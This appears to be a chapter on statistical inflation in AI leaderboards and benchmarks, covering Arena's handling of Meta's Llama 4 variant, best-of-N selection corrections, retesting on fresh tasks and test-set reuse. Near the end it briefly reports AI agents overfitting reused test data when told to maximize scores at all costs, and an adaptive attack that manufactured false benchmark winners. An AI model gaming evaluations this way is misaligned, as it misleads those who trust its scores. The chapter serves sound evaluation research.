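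In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the Arena leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the result confused users. The version on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", differed from the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had customized the experimental version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said it would add the public version to the leaderboard.

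Statistical corrections can't solve this problem. More votes on the experimental version would have given a more precise score for a model the public couldn't download. Someone deciding whether to use Llama 4 needed a score for the version Meta had released.

When Singh and colleagues published their criticism later that month, Arena responded that under its policy developers couldn't simply report their highest test score, because it published only the score of the model they released. A company can still test 27 variants and release the highest scorer under this policy, though it can't attach one variant's score to another as long as someone checks that the released model is the one that was tested.

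Private testing also gives developers data that they can use to tune later models. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants at once, the share of prompts they collected rose to 19.4%, from 5.9% with a single variant. These prompts are useful because visitors repeat themselves. About 7% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January 2025. (In July 2025 Arena strengthened its filter for very frequent prompts, which now removes about a tenth of all votes.)

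To measure how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, and used GPT-4o as the judge. MMLU is a broad exam of academic knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
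|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" improvement the paper became known for. On Arena's scale, it would equal a gain of about 200 points against this one opponent, far more than luck could add. The MMLU scores fell slightly, so the training seems to have taught the model which answers win on this kind of prompt without adding general knowledge.

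Arena objected that no human had voted in this experiment and that ArenaHard is a different benchmark from Arena. Singh and colleagues point out that rankings on the two are correlated at 98.6%. But a high correlation among ordinary models doesn't guarantee that a model tuned on Arena's prompts would gain as much with human voters as with GPT-4o. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that tuning to the leaderboard can work, though only weak evidence of how many points it adds.

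### Arena's rules since then

Arena's rule changes address some of these problems. The first, in LMArena's policy of May 2025, applied only to developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel. LMArena labeled their scores "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

On September 18, 2025, Arena introduced a broader label, "preliminary". It applies to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, however many variants the developer tried, and stays until the model has received "enough" fresh votes. The broader scope is an improvement because even two variants allow some selection. But Arena no longer specifies how many votes are enough, so outsiders can't predict when the label will be removed or how much inflation will remain then.

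Arena's April 30, 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also contains a rule relevant to the Llama 4 case. A developer can have a model listed shortly before its general release if it lets visitors chat with the model on Arena and publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks. The developer must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can evaluate it again.

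The rule works best for open-weight models, because anyone can run the released files and compare the answers. If a model is available only through its developer's service, outsiders have to trust the developer or notice a difference in behavior. The policy doesn't describe how Arena would check.

The newer text, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, was in force in late October 2026 and keeps the "preliminary" label and the requirement of identical models. It adds that the release must be global and generally accessible. It also limits the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models", which excludes services built on another company's model. It drops an earlier remark that new and leading models might appear in more battles, though Arena can still adjust how often it shows a model.

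Private testing continues much as before. Under the current rules, a developer can submit several unreleased variants, each under its own anonymous name. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant unless the developer withdraws it first. Arena then sends the developer the results privately and removes the variant from the site. It also shares conversations with the developer to help improve the model. Once a model is public, however, the developer can't stop a test that has begun, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

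Singh and colleagues had asked for the public-model rule to cover private variants. They wanted Arena to ban the withdrawal of scores, cap the number of variants per developer and publish the results of every variant tested. Arena has adopted none of these proposals. A cap would limit how much a developer could gain from luck, and it might reduce quality only slightly when votes are scarce. Publishing every variant's score would do more, because readers could then estimate the true spread and make the correction themselves. For now, readers can learn from a "preliminary" label that a model went through private testing, but not how many other variants its developer tried or how those variants scored.

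## Judging a claim when the number of hidden variants is unknown

We can't tell from a published score how many variants the developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many there could have been before the published lead stopped being good evidence that the developer has a better model than a particular rival. We need to know much less about the developer's private testing if the lead would be convincing even as the best of 100 tries than if it would be convincing only as a single try.

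### The file-drawer number

Yang and Chen took the idea from research on unpublished studies. Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, described an extreme possibility: the journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by luck, and the other 95% are in researchers' file drawers. Nobody can count the missing studies, so Rosenthal calculated how many it would take to cancel a published finding. If m studies have results z₁ to z_m, each measured in standard errors, the number is

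N = (z₁ + … + z_m)² / 1.645² − m

For ten studies that average 1.5 standard errors, this gives 73 missing studies with an average result of zero. Rosenthal suggested treating a finding as safe if N is more than 5m + 10, which is 60 here. *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos, 2014) reports that reviews of psychology and ecology found the method to be the second most common check for publication bias.

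Rosenthal's formula has a serious flaw: it assumes that the unpublished studies average zero. *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference* (Scargle, 1999) illustrates this with 1,000 studies of an effect that doesn't exist. Luck makes 50 of them significant, and only those 50 are published, with an average result of 2.06 standard errors. The formula implies that nearly 3,900 unpublished studies would be needed to cancel them, far above the safety limit of 260. In fact, the 950 unpublished studies are enough. They average −0.11 because the highest results have been taken out, and 950 × −0.11 roughly cancels 50 × 2.06.

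Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, advised its reviewers against the method in an earlier edition of its handbook. One reason was that the answer depends heavily on assumptions about the missing studies. Another was that the method deals only with whether a result is significant, when doctors need to know the size of the effect.

Yang and Chen avoid Scargle's objection because they model the selection. In their calculation, the hidden variants are the ones that scored lower than the published one. Cochrane's second objection still applies, since the method tests whether a lead is real but doesn't estimate how much of the lead is real.

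### The Bonferroni correction

The first step is to divide the published lead by the standard error of the gap between the two models on their shared tasks. In the earlier example of two models that disagreed on 45 of 500 tasks, model B led model A by three points with a standard error of 1.3, so the standardized lead, z, is about 2.2. If B were no better than A and B's developer had tested no other variants, z would exceed 1.645 only 5% of the time. B's lead passes this test, which uses 1.645 rather than 1.96 because only a lead in B's favor counts.

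If B was the best of several variants, the threshold must be higher, and the simplest way to raise it is the Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one of k variants gets a misleadingly large lead is at most k times the chance for a single variant, so we divide the 5% by k. For 27 variants, the number Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, this leaves 0.19% for each and raises the threshold to 2.90, which B's lead would not reach.

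The same correction also gives the largest number of variants at which a lead is still significant. The probability of getting a z of 2.61 or higher by luck alone in one try is 0.45%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 0.45% gives about 11, so the lead is significant if it is the best of up to 11 variants.

The Bonferroni correction is valid however the variants are related, but it is too strict when they are similar. If a developer tested 27 copies that gave identical answers, all would get the same score, and choosing the highest would gain nothing. Yang and Chen's method takes this similarity into account.

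### Shared and separate noise

Yang and Chen test the hypothesis that none of the developer's variants is truly better than the rival. Under this hypothesis, all the variants could be much worse than the rival, or some could be worse and some equal. A worse variant is less likely to get a large lead by luck, so a false lead is most likely when every variant is exactly as good as the rival. If the published lead would be improbable even then, it would be at least as improbable in every other case the hypothesis allows.

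In the hardest case, each variant's standardized lead is pure noise, which Yang and Chen divide into two parts:

lead of variant v = √r × H + √(1 − r) × ε_v

H is the same for all the variants. It contains the luck that the whole family had with the tasks and the rival's luck, which is shared because every variant is measured against the same rival score. Each variant also has its own ε_v. H and the ε_v are independent, and each follows the standard bell curve. The correlation between two variants' leads is r.

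For a given value h of the shared part, a variant's lead stays below z if its own noise is less than (z − √r × h)/√(1 − r). The chance that all k variants stay below z is the kth power of the chance for one. Subtracting this from one gives the chance that at least one variant exceeds z, and averaging over h gives

P(highest lead > z) = ∫ [1 − Φ((z − √r × h) / √(1 − r))^k] φ(h) dh

The correlation r comes from two others:

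r = 1 − (1 − ρ_w) / (2(1 − ρ_b))

The within-family correlation, ρ_w, measures how closely the scores of one developer's variants move together when the tasks are redrawn, and ρ_b measures the same thing for a variant and the rival. An outsider can estimate ρ_b from the two published models' answers, but can't observe ρ_w. Yang and Chen found an average ρ_b of 0.50 between models from different developers, and at that value r equals ρ_w. Even if all the scores were unrelated, r would be 0.5, because the rival's luck would still affect every lead.

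Yang and Chen checked the formula on 20 fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained. They adjusted the results so that all the variants were as good as the base model, redrew the questions 100,000 times and picked the winner each time. The winner led by more than 2.6 standard errors in 4.8% of the draws, and the formula gave 5.6%, so it was slightly too strict. Across 18 such checks with different families and rivals, the formula was clearly too lenient in only one, where it gave 18.5% instead of 18.9%. Fine-tuning had damaged that family's mathematics so much that its scores no longer had the same amount of noise as the rival's.

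### Reading the curve

For a given lead, we can assume a within-family correlation and find the largest k at which the probability is at most 5%. Repeating this for every correlation gives what Yang and Chen call a sensitivity curve.

Suppose the curve for a claim is at 17 for a correlation of 0.56. If every pair of the developer's variants has a correlation of at least 0.56, the published lead is significant as the best of up to 17 variants, but it would not be significant as the best of 27. The 17 is not an estimate of how many variants the developer tested, which could have been one or 500.

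The more similar the variants are, the less the noise in their scores differs, so it takes more of them to produce a given lead by luck. The table shows the lead needed when there are 27 variants and ρ_b is 0.5. The last column gives the number of independent tries that would require the same lead.

| Within-family correlation | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent tries |
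|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 19 |
| Any (Bonferroni) | 2.90 | 27 |

With a standard error of 2 points, a developer with a single model would need a lead of 3.3 points, and one with 27 variants would need between 4.6 and 5.8. Most of the increase comes from the number of variants, and the rest depends on the correlation.

The calculation has to use the lowest correlation between any two variants. An average could hide a variant that is unlike the others and so gives the developer an extra chance at a lucky score. When Yang and Chen used the family's average correlation in 96 checks on single benchmarks, the formula was clearly too lenient in four. It was never clearly too lenient when they used the lowest correlation.

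### Which correlation to use

Two variants of one model usually get most of the same questions right, but Yang and Chen show that their scores can be much less correlated than this overlap suggests. The correlation has to be calculated for the score used in the ranking.

Yang and Chen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B in five different ways and tested the variants on the benchmarks MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 grade-school mathematics problems). With all the questions pooled, the typical correlation between two variants was 0.90. When they instead took the plain average of the two benchmark scores, the correlation was only 0.46. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran for models with downloadable weights, ranked models by a plain average of this kind.

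This is because GSM8K, the smaller benchmark, supplies most of the noise. It has about a tenth as many questions as MMLU, so its score has roughly ten times the variance, yet it counts for half of the average. GSM8K accounted for 91% of the variance in the average, and MMLU for the other 9%. The variants' correlation was 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU, and weighting these by the variance shares gives about 0.45. MMLU dominates the pooled figure because it has most of the questions.

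Both figures assume that a new version of MMLU would have different questions on the same 57 subjects. When Yang and Chen redrew whole subjects instead, the correlation of the combined score rose from 0.46 to 0.92, and MMLU's share of the variance rose from 9% to 87%. Both rose because a test with more law and less physics would raise or lower the scores of all five variants together. The lower figures are right for a claim about these 57 subjects, and the higher ones are right for a claim about academic knowledge in general.

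The correlation also varies between families. The table gives values for the ranked score, with questions redrawn individually. The public families come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with scores from its six benchmarks. Yang and Chen trained the others and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K.

| Variants | Typical correlation | Lowest for any pair |
|---|---|---|
| 12 public families, 3 to 8 models each | 0.71 | 0.57 |
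| 20 fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 20 fine-tunes of Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 20 fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 10 versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on preferences | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The last group learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better. This training changed the models little, so their scores stayed close together. How a developer made its variants affected the correlation more than the choice of base model did.

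None of these families comes from a leading AI company, whose private variants could be more or less alike than these. Kim, Garg and colleagues provide some indirect evidence in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random guessing. The overlap was greater between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also greater between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

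If the same is true of scores, a leading company's variants may be more alike than the small models in the table. But they may also be more like rivals' models, which would weaken the company's claim. A higher ρ_b removes shared noise from the leads, so selection can act on a larger share of the noise that remains.

On Arena, similarity between variants does little to reduce the role of luck in the best score, because each variant receives its own votes. Yang and Chen examined five pairs of models from the same company in public Arena data and found correlations close to zero.

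### The audit of 394 claims

Yang and Chen applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Using 395 models' answers to 28,659 questions, they tested 394 claims that a model was better than another developer's neighboring model in the ranking. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and 95% of the leads were below 0.78. Only three exceeded 1.645, the threshold for a developer with a single model.

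The leads are so small partly because so many models share one ranking. Among 394 random pairs of equally good models, about 20 leads would exceed the threshold by luck in a given direction. The audit found fewer because sorting puts models with similar scores next to each other. The audit shows that a difference of one place means almost nothing on this leaderboard, but the model in 10th place could still be clearly better than the one in 200th.

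*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found larger gaps among fewer models, using a stricter standard. A benchmark must be big enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap as large as the published one, which requires a lead of 2.80 standard errors. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbors in the top ten fell short. Six fell short when Kotawala allowed for models doing well or badly on whole subjects. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons fell short, although more than half of the 40 were between models over five points apart.

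If ρ_b is 0.5, a lead that meets Kotawala's standard would also be significant as the best of 27 variants with a correlation of 0.42 or more, although the standard itself doesn't concern hidden variants.

A lead that fails Yang and Chen's test may still be real. Failing means only that luck and selection could have produced a lead of that size under the stated assumptions. It doesn't suggest that the developer tested variants in private, because a developer that submitted its only model would also fail if its lead was small. Yang and Chen therefore call such claims "not margin-certified" and never "refuted".

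### First place, and a claim that survived

Hidden variants mattered most for the claim of first place. The model led its rival by about 1.05 percentage points with a standard error of 0.40, so z was 2.61. That is strong evidence if the developer tried only one model. The table shows, for different correlations, how many variants the developer could have tried before the lead stopped being strong evidence.

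| Lowest correlation between variants | Variants allowed, basic calculation | Variants allowed, with uncertain inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The basic calculation treats the standard error and the correlation with the rival as known, but both are estimated from the winning model's own answers. A developer that picks the highest scorer may also pick one whose estimates happen to be favorable. The last column accounts for this by using cautious values for both. The Bonferroni correction allows 11 variants at any correlation, but it uses the unadjusted standard error, so it is comparable only with the basic calculation.

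For the lead to be significant as the best of 27 variants, the correlation between variants would have to be at least 0.69 in the basic calculation, or 0.85 with uncertain inputs. When Yang and Chen redrew questions individually, the highest correlation for any family they measured on a ranked score was 0.79. Four of 45 other public families exceeded 0.85, but only on MMLU-Pro by itself. The claim is therefore good evidence if the developer tried five variants, but weak evidence if it tried 20 or more, unless those variants were unusually similar.

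Redrawing whole subjects didn't help the claim, even though it can make variants look much more alike. It also raised the correlation with the rival from 0.57 to 0.76, and the correlation required for 27 variants from 0.69 to 0.86.

The second-place model had a larger lead, 3.26 standard errors, but its correlation with the rival was 0.87. If 27 variants all correlate that strongly with the same rival, they must also correlate strongly with one another, and a within-family correlation of 0.56 is too low to be possible. Yang and Chen's formula gives no result in such cases. The Bonferroni correction still applies, and the lead remains significant after correcting for 27 variants. The third-place lead, 1.81 standard errors, was significant only if the developer had tried one or two variants.

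The clearest success was on the second version of the leaderboard, where the fourth-place model led its rival by 3.01 standard errors. This exceeds the Bonferroni threshold of 2.90 for 27 variants and would still pass with as many as 38. The lead also passed every version of Yang and Chen's test at correlations of 0.42 and 0.56, so the similarity of the hidden variants hardly matters for this claim.

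Passing the test is evidence that at least one of the developer's variants is truly better than the rival, though it may not be the released one. If the assumptions hold, the same threshold also limits the chance of approving a released model that is no better than its rival to at most 5%.

The test doesn't correct for the selection involved in searching a whole leaderboard for claims that pass. To check whether this was a serious problem, Yang and Chen simulated the first leaderboard with all its models equally good. The winner led the best model from another developer by more than 1.5 standard errors in only 0.17% of the simulations, because that model had also been lucky. This is reassuring for that leaderboard but may not hold for others.

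### One stricter threshold for everyone

In *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, the economists McCloskey and Michaillat (2020) propose a simpler way to handle hidden tries. They point out that correcting for a fixed number of tries may fail, because if a journal requires results that would be significant as the best of ten, researchers can try 20 times. The paper models a researcher who keeps collecting new data until a result is significant or time runs out, and looks for a threshold that gives the right error rate after the researcher has adapted to it.

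The solution is a Bonferroni correction for the average number of tries a researcher would make under the new threshold. McCloskey and Michaillat estimate this number at about five, using records of how often studies in medicine and the social sciences are finished. This correction raises the threshold for a one-sided test from 1.65 to 2.31.

By this standard, the first-place lead of 2.61 would pass. But five is probably too low for AI benchmarks. The figure comes from fields where each try requires collecting new data, which can take months, whereas a developer that already has its variants can test another one much faster. The warning about incentives still applies to leaderboards. If a leaderboard accepted any lead that was significant as the best of 27 variants, developers would have a reason to test more than 27.

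### Variants that learn from the scores

Yang and Chen's guarantee holds only if the developer fixed its set of candidates before seeing their benchmark scores. The developer may then choose among them in any way. But developers often test a model, study its mistakes, train a better version and test again. Each new variant then depends on luck in the earlier scores, and the formula no longer limits the error. The Bonferroni correction for the number of variants doesn't solve this either, because the developer could have built many other variants if the early scores had been different.

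Yang and Chen's verdicts are all conditional because they couldn't confirm that any of the developers whose claims they examined had fixed its set of candidates in advance. Public records give only a rough idea of how many variants developers try. The 1,663 organizations in the Open LLM Leaderboard's submission history submitted an average of six models each, and 3.2% submitted at least 27. Those counts include unrelated models and leave out any tested privately.

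For future claims, Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask each developer for the number of candidates and a record of how it settled on the list. The leaderboard could then publish the sensitivity curve beside the score. A leaderboard with every candidate's answers could also measure the within-family correlation directly instead of assuming it.

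## Testing the winner again on fresh data

A second test on new tasks gives a fair score even when the first score was lucky, because the new tasks, like fresh votes on Chatbot Arena, played no part in choosing the winner. This works even if the tester doesn't know how many variants were tried. For example, if 27 variants all have a true score of 70% and each takes its own 500 tasks, the best one will score about 74%. On another 500 tasks, it will average 70%.

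### Why the second score is lower

If the new tasks are as hard as the old ones, the drop in score measures how much of the first score came from luck or overfitting. Overfitting means tailoring a model to the particular tasks in a test, for example by training on them or by repeatedly adjusting the model until its score on them rises. The retest alone doesn't show whether luck, overfitting or harder tasks caused the drop.

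Retesting other models alongside the winner helps to answer the last question. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition models. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. The drop was smaller for newer models, even though their developers had had more time to tune them to the old images, so overfitting to the test was probably not the main cause. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the experiment to a larger collection and found that the old scores, though too high for new photographs, ranked the models in almost exactly the same order as the new scores did.

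If the winner's score drops more than the other models' scores on the fresh data, the extra drop comes from luck or overfitting, and its size helps show which. Luck in the choice of tasks added about one point to the leaders' scores on SWE-bench Verified, so an extra drop of two points could easily be luck, while an extra drop of ten would suggest overfitting.

### Splitting a benchmark in half

Xu and colleagues imitated a retest without writing any new tasks. They split each of their 14 benchmarks in half at random, ranked the models on one half and checked the winner's score on the other. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark and averaged the differences. Across the benchmarks, the first-place score was off by 2.38 points on average. Their correction for luck, calculated from the first half alone, reduced this error to 0.73 points. For second to fifth place, it reduced the errors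 from 1.10–1.43 points to 0.50–0.74.

Both halves come from the same benchmark, so harder tasks can't explain the difference. But a model that had trained on the benchmark's questions would do well on both halves, so the test wouldn't detect that training. The 2.38 points also overstate the inflation on the full benchmarks, because halving the number of tasks makes the winner's luck about 1.4 times as large.

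### From public to hidden tasks

Contests with a hidden second round test for more than luck. The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge was for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment, such as chillers. In one track, teams tried to improve how an agent plans its work, and in another, how it carries out the plan. Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organizers then tested each team's best public submission on 11 hidden scenarios about unfamiliar types of equipment.

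Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, report that the average planning score fell from 54.0% on the public scenarios to 42.7% on the hidden ones. Picking each team's best submission would cause some of that drop, and unfamiliar equipment or overfitting to the public scenarios could contribute. The hidden scenarios may also have been harder by chance, since each round had only 11. Averaging over 20 teams doesn't remove this kind of luck, because all the teams faced the same scenarios. The order of the teams held up fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two rounds.

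In the execution track, the average fell by only 1.4 points, but the public scores didn't predict the hidden ones (rank correlation −0.13). The public leader dropped from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. Patel and colleagues conclude that the public scores contained no information about hidden performance. That is too strong for 13 teams, since the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5. The contest's final ranking gave the public score twice the weight of the hidden one, so it kept much of the luck that the second round could have removed.

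### Twenty small corrections

The clearest example of selection by one contestant comes from a contest to measure muscles in ultrasound images. It ran on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants could see their scores on 103 public images, and the final ranking used 206 private ones. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) analyzes the author's own entry, which came 69th of 690.

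Late in the contest, Kooklan tried about 20 small corrections and kept the ones that worked best on the public images. These corrections lowered the public score by 0.0092 but raised the private score by 0.0003, and lower scores are better. Only 9 of the 20 corrections moved both scores in the same direction, about as many as expected by chance. Kooklan estimates the noise in the effect of one correction at 0.005 to 0.008. If all 20 had been worthless and equally noisy, the best would still have seemed to improve the score by about 0.009 to 0.015, so luck alone can explain the public gain.

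Larger changes were more reliable. Of the 29 changes that moved the public score by at least 0.01 at any stage of the work, 23 moved the private score in the same direction.

Kooklan's final entry worsened from 0.239 on the public images to 0.276 on the private ones. Much of this drop in performance, which looks like severe overfitting, may have come from harder images, because another contestant's program, which Kooklan ran unchanged, also worsened, from 0.307 to 0.340. Comparing the effect of each correction on the two sets avoids this problem, because within each set the entries with and without the correction are scored on the same images.

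### How many tasks a retest needs

A retest removes the bias from selection, but its score is still noisy. For a model that solves 79% of tasks, the score on 500 fresh tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the drop from its score on an earlier 500 has a standard error of 2.6 points. One retest therefore can't show whether luck added a point to a particular winner's original score. Xu and colleagues could measure such small effects only by averaging thousands of splits.

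Comparing two models on the same new tasks is more precise. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks required. With one run per model, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap Δ at the two-sided 5% level takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / Δ²

tasks, where v is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a single task. If both models solve about a share p of the tasks and their results have correlation ρ, then

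v = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

For two models that score near 75% with a correlation of 0.5, v is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1875. Detecting a one-point gap then takes 7.84 × 0.1875 / 0.01², or 14,700 tasks. The table also shows other gaps and correlations.

| True gap | Separate tasks (correlation 0) | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 29,400 | 14,700 | 5,900 |
| 2 points | 7,400 | 3,700 | 1,500 |
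| 3 points | 3,300 | 1,600 | 650 |
| 5 points | 1,200 | 590 | 240 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable default. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the variance of the difference was close to p(1 − p), which is what a correlation of 0.5 gives. At that correlation, a test with 500 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of about 5.4 points or more. Detecting a gap of 0.8 points, the median rise in the SWE-bench Verified record during 2025, would take about 23,000 tasks.

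Retesting several finalists takes more tasks than retesting one. Four models make six pairs to compare. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) calculates that if all four were equally good and the six tests were independent, the chance of finding at least one false difference would be 26%. In the paper's simulation, where the tests were related, it was about 19%. A Bonferroni correction for six tests controls this risk but requires about 50% more tasks. If the developer then publishes the best retest score among the finalists, that score again tends to be too high because of the winner's curse.

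A larger benchmark also reduces the inflation in the first test, but only slowly. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the winner's inflation takes about four times as many tasks. Cutting the inflation on SWE-bench Verified from 0.90 points to 0.45 would take about 2,000 tasks, and cutting it to 0.1 would take about 40,000. The rule assumes the top models are equally good. If they differ, the inflation shrinks faster, because the model that is actually best wins more often when there are more tasks.

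### What repeated runs can replace

Running the existing tasks several times is cheaper than writing thousands of good new ones, but as with a single model's score, it shrinks only the part of the variance v that comes from variation between runs. K runs of each model divide that part by K.

Suppose variation between runs accounts for two thirds of the 0.1875 variance. The number of tasks needed to detect a one-point gap then falls from 14,700 with one run per task to 7,350 with four and 5,880 with ten. More runs can't reduce it below 4,900. Using four runs instead of one halves the number of tasks but doubles the total number of answers, so repeating runs makes sense when tasks are scarce and runs are cheap.

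Wang found that variation between runs usually contributes more to the gap between two models than the choice of tasks does, which makes repetition worthwhile for many comparisons. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, ten answers to each question instead of one lower the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. (Miller's variance contains a small arithmetic slip, and the corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8.)

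Slightly altered copies of a task have the same limitation as repeated runs. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests models on 100 mathematics problem templates, each filled in 20 ways. A model's score in one language has a standard error of 2.29 points. Halving that error would take about 400 templates, while adding more versions of the same 100 would reduce it by at most 3.4%, no matter how many were added.

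Repeated runs also can't reveal overfitting. A model that has memorized the answers to the old tasks will keep getting them right.

### How a hidden test set wears out

Keeping the answers secret doesn't fully protect a test, because every score reveals something about them. Suppose a contestant who knows nothing submits random answers to 500 yes-or-no questions, 100 times. About half of the submissions score above 50% by luck. The contestant keeps those and combines them by taking the most common answer to each question. The combined submission will score about 60%, compared with about 56% for the best single submission. With 1,000 submissions, the same method will score about 79%, even though the contestant would still get only about 50% on new questions.

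Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed an early remedy. If a new submission beats the contestant's best reported score by more than a fixed step, their leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it shows the old score again. With a step of a few points, most of the random guesses above would reveal almost nothing, but small real improvements would also go unreported.

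In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, k. The Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3), where n is the number of test questions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would multiply the ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error by 10, but the limit on the Ladder's error by only about 1.26. On real submissions from a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced nearly the same leaderboard as Kaggle's own system.

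The guarantee weakens if one contestant uses many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test questions sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. In the AssetOpsBench challenge, 78 of the 149 registered teams listed more than one username, though this doesn't mean the teams used the extra usernames to get around the limits.

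Ordinary reuse of test data has done less damage than the worst case suggests. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) report in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that a study of more than a hundred Kaggle contests found little serious overfitting. In their own experiments, AI agents developed models for eight datasets, in up to several hundred rounds each, and the agents' scores on the reused test data stayed close to their scores on data they never saw. Telling the agents only whether each model beat their previous best worked as well as giving them the full score.

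Bertran and colleagues think overfitting was rare because successful strategies are simple. A fresh agent with no access to the test data could usually match the first agent's result from a 32-token description of the strategy. The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the test examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the score on the reused data was then more than 10% better than on unseen data. Fresh agents working from short descriptions reproduced none of those 38 results, but all but 6 of the other 64. Rebuilding a record-setting model from a short description is therefore another way to check it for overfitting.

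These results are less reassuring for a benchmark of 500 tasks. The reused sets had at least 5,000 examples, so their scores were at most a third as noisy and the agents could gain less from luck.

Many AI benchmarks also report scores in several categories, which makes reuse riskier. With a single ranking, a developer learns much only from a new record, but with ten categories, many more submissions are the best at something, and the developer learns more about the test from each one. Allouah and Duchi (2026, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*) proved that the worst-case number of test questions needed grows with log k when the number of categories is fixed, but with √k when there are enough categories.

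Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the random-guessing trick. Each submission used a random rule to send every question to one of two models, and the final submission combined the rules that had looked good. When the attacker could see category scores, 95% of the attacks produced a false winner, meaning a system that came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the attacker could see only new records in the overall score, 48.5% of the attacks produced one. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

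### What to disclose with a record

A reader can judge a record much better if the developer discloses a few facts about how it chose the result:

| Disclosure | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of runs and variants tried, including private ones | Correct the score for best-of-N selection |
| Rule for choosing the published result, fixed before the scores came in | Check that the correction fits the way the developer chose |
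| Scores of all runs and variants | Estimate how much of the winner's lead is skill |
| Results for each task, ideally from several runs | Compare models on shared tasks and estimate the winner's luck |
| Earlier submissions to the same test and the feedback received | Judge the risk of overfitting |

Reporting the number of runs takes almost no effort, yet Bjarnason and colleagues note that papers on coding agents too rarely do it. Miller also recommends publishing the standard error, the number of questions and, if some questions are related, the number of groups. Wang asks leaderboards to release results for each question, so that outsiders can measure the noise themselves.

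Publishing results for each task can make a test harder to reuse, because they are the most detailed feedback a developer can get. Leaderboard operators can avoid much of this problem by releasing the results when they retire a set of tasks, or by giving them earlier to an independent auditor.

A retest on fresh tasks needs less disclosure than a first test, because the number of earlier tries no longer biases the score. But the developer still has to commit in advance to one model, one set of tasks and a fixed number of runs, and to publish the result whatever it is.
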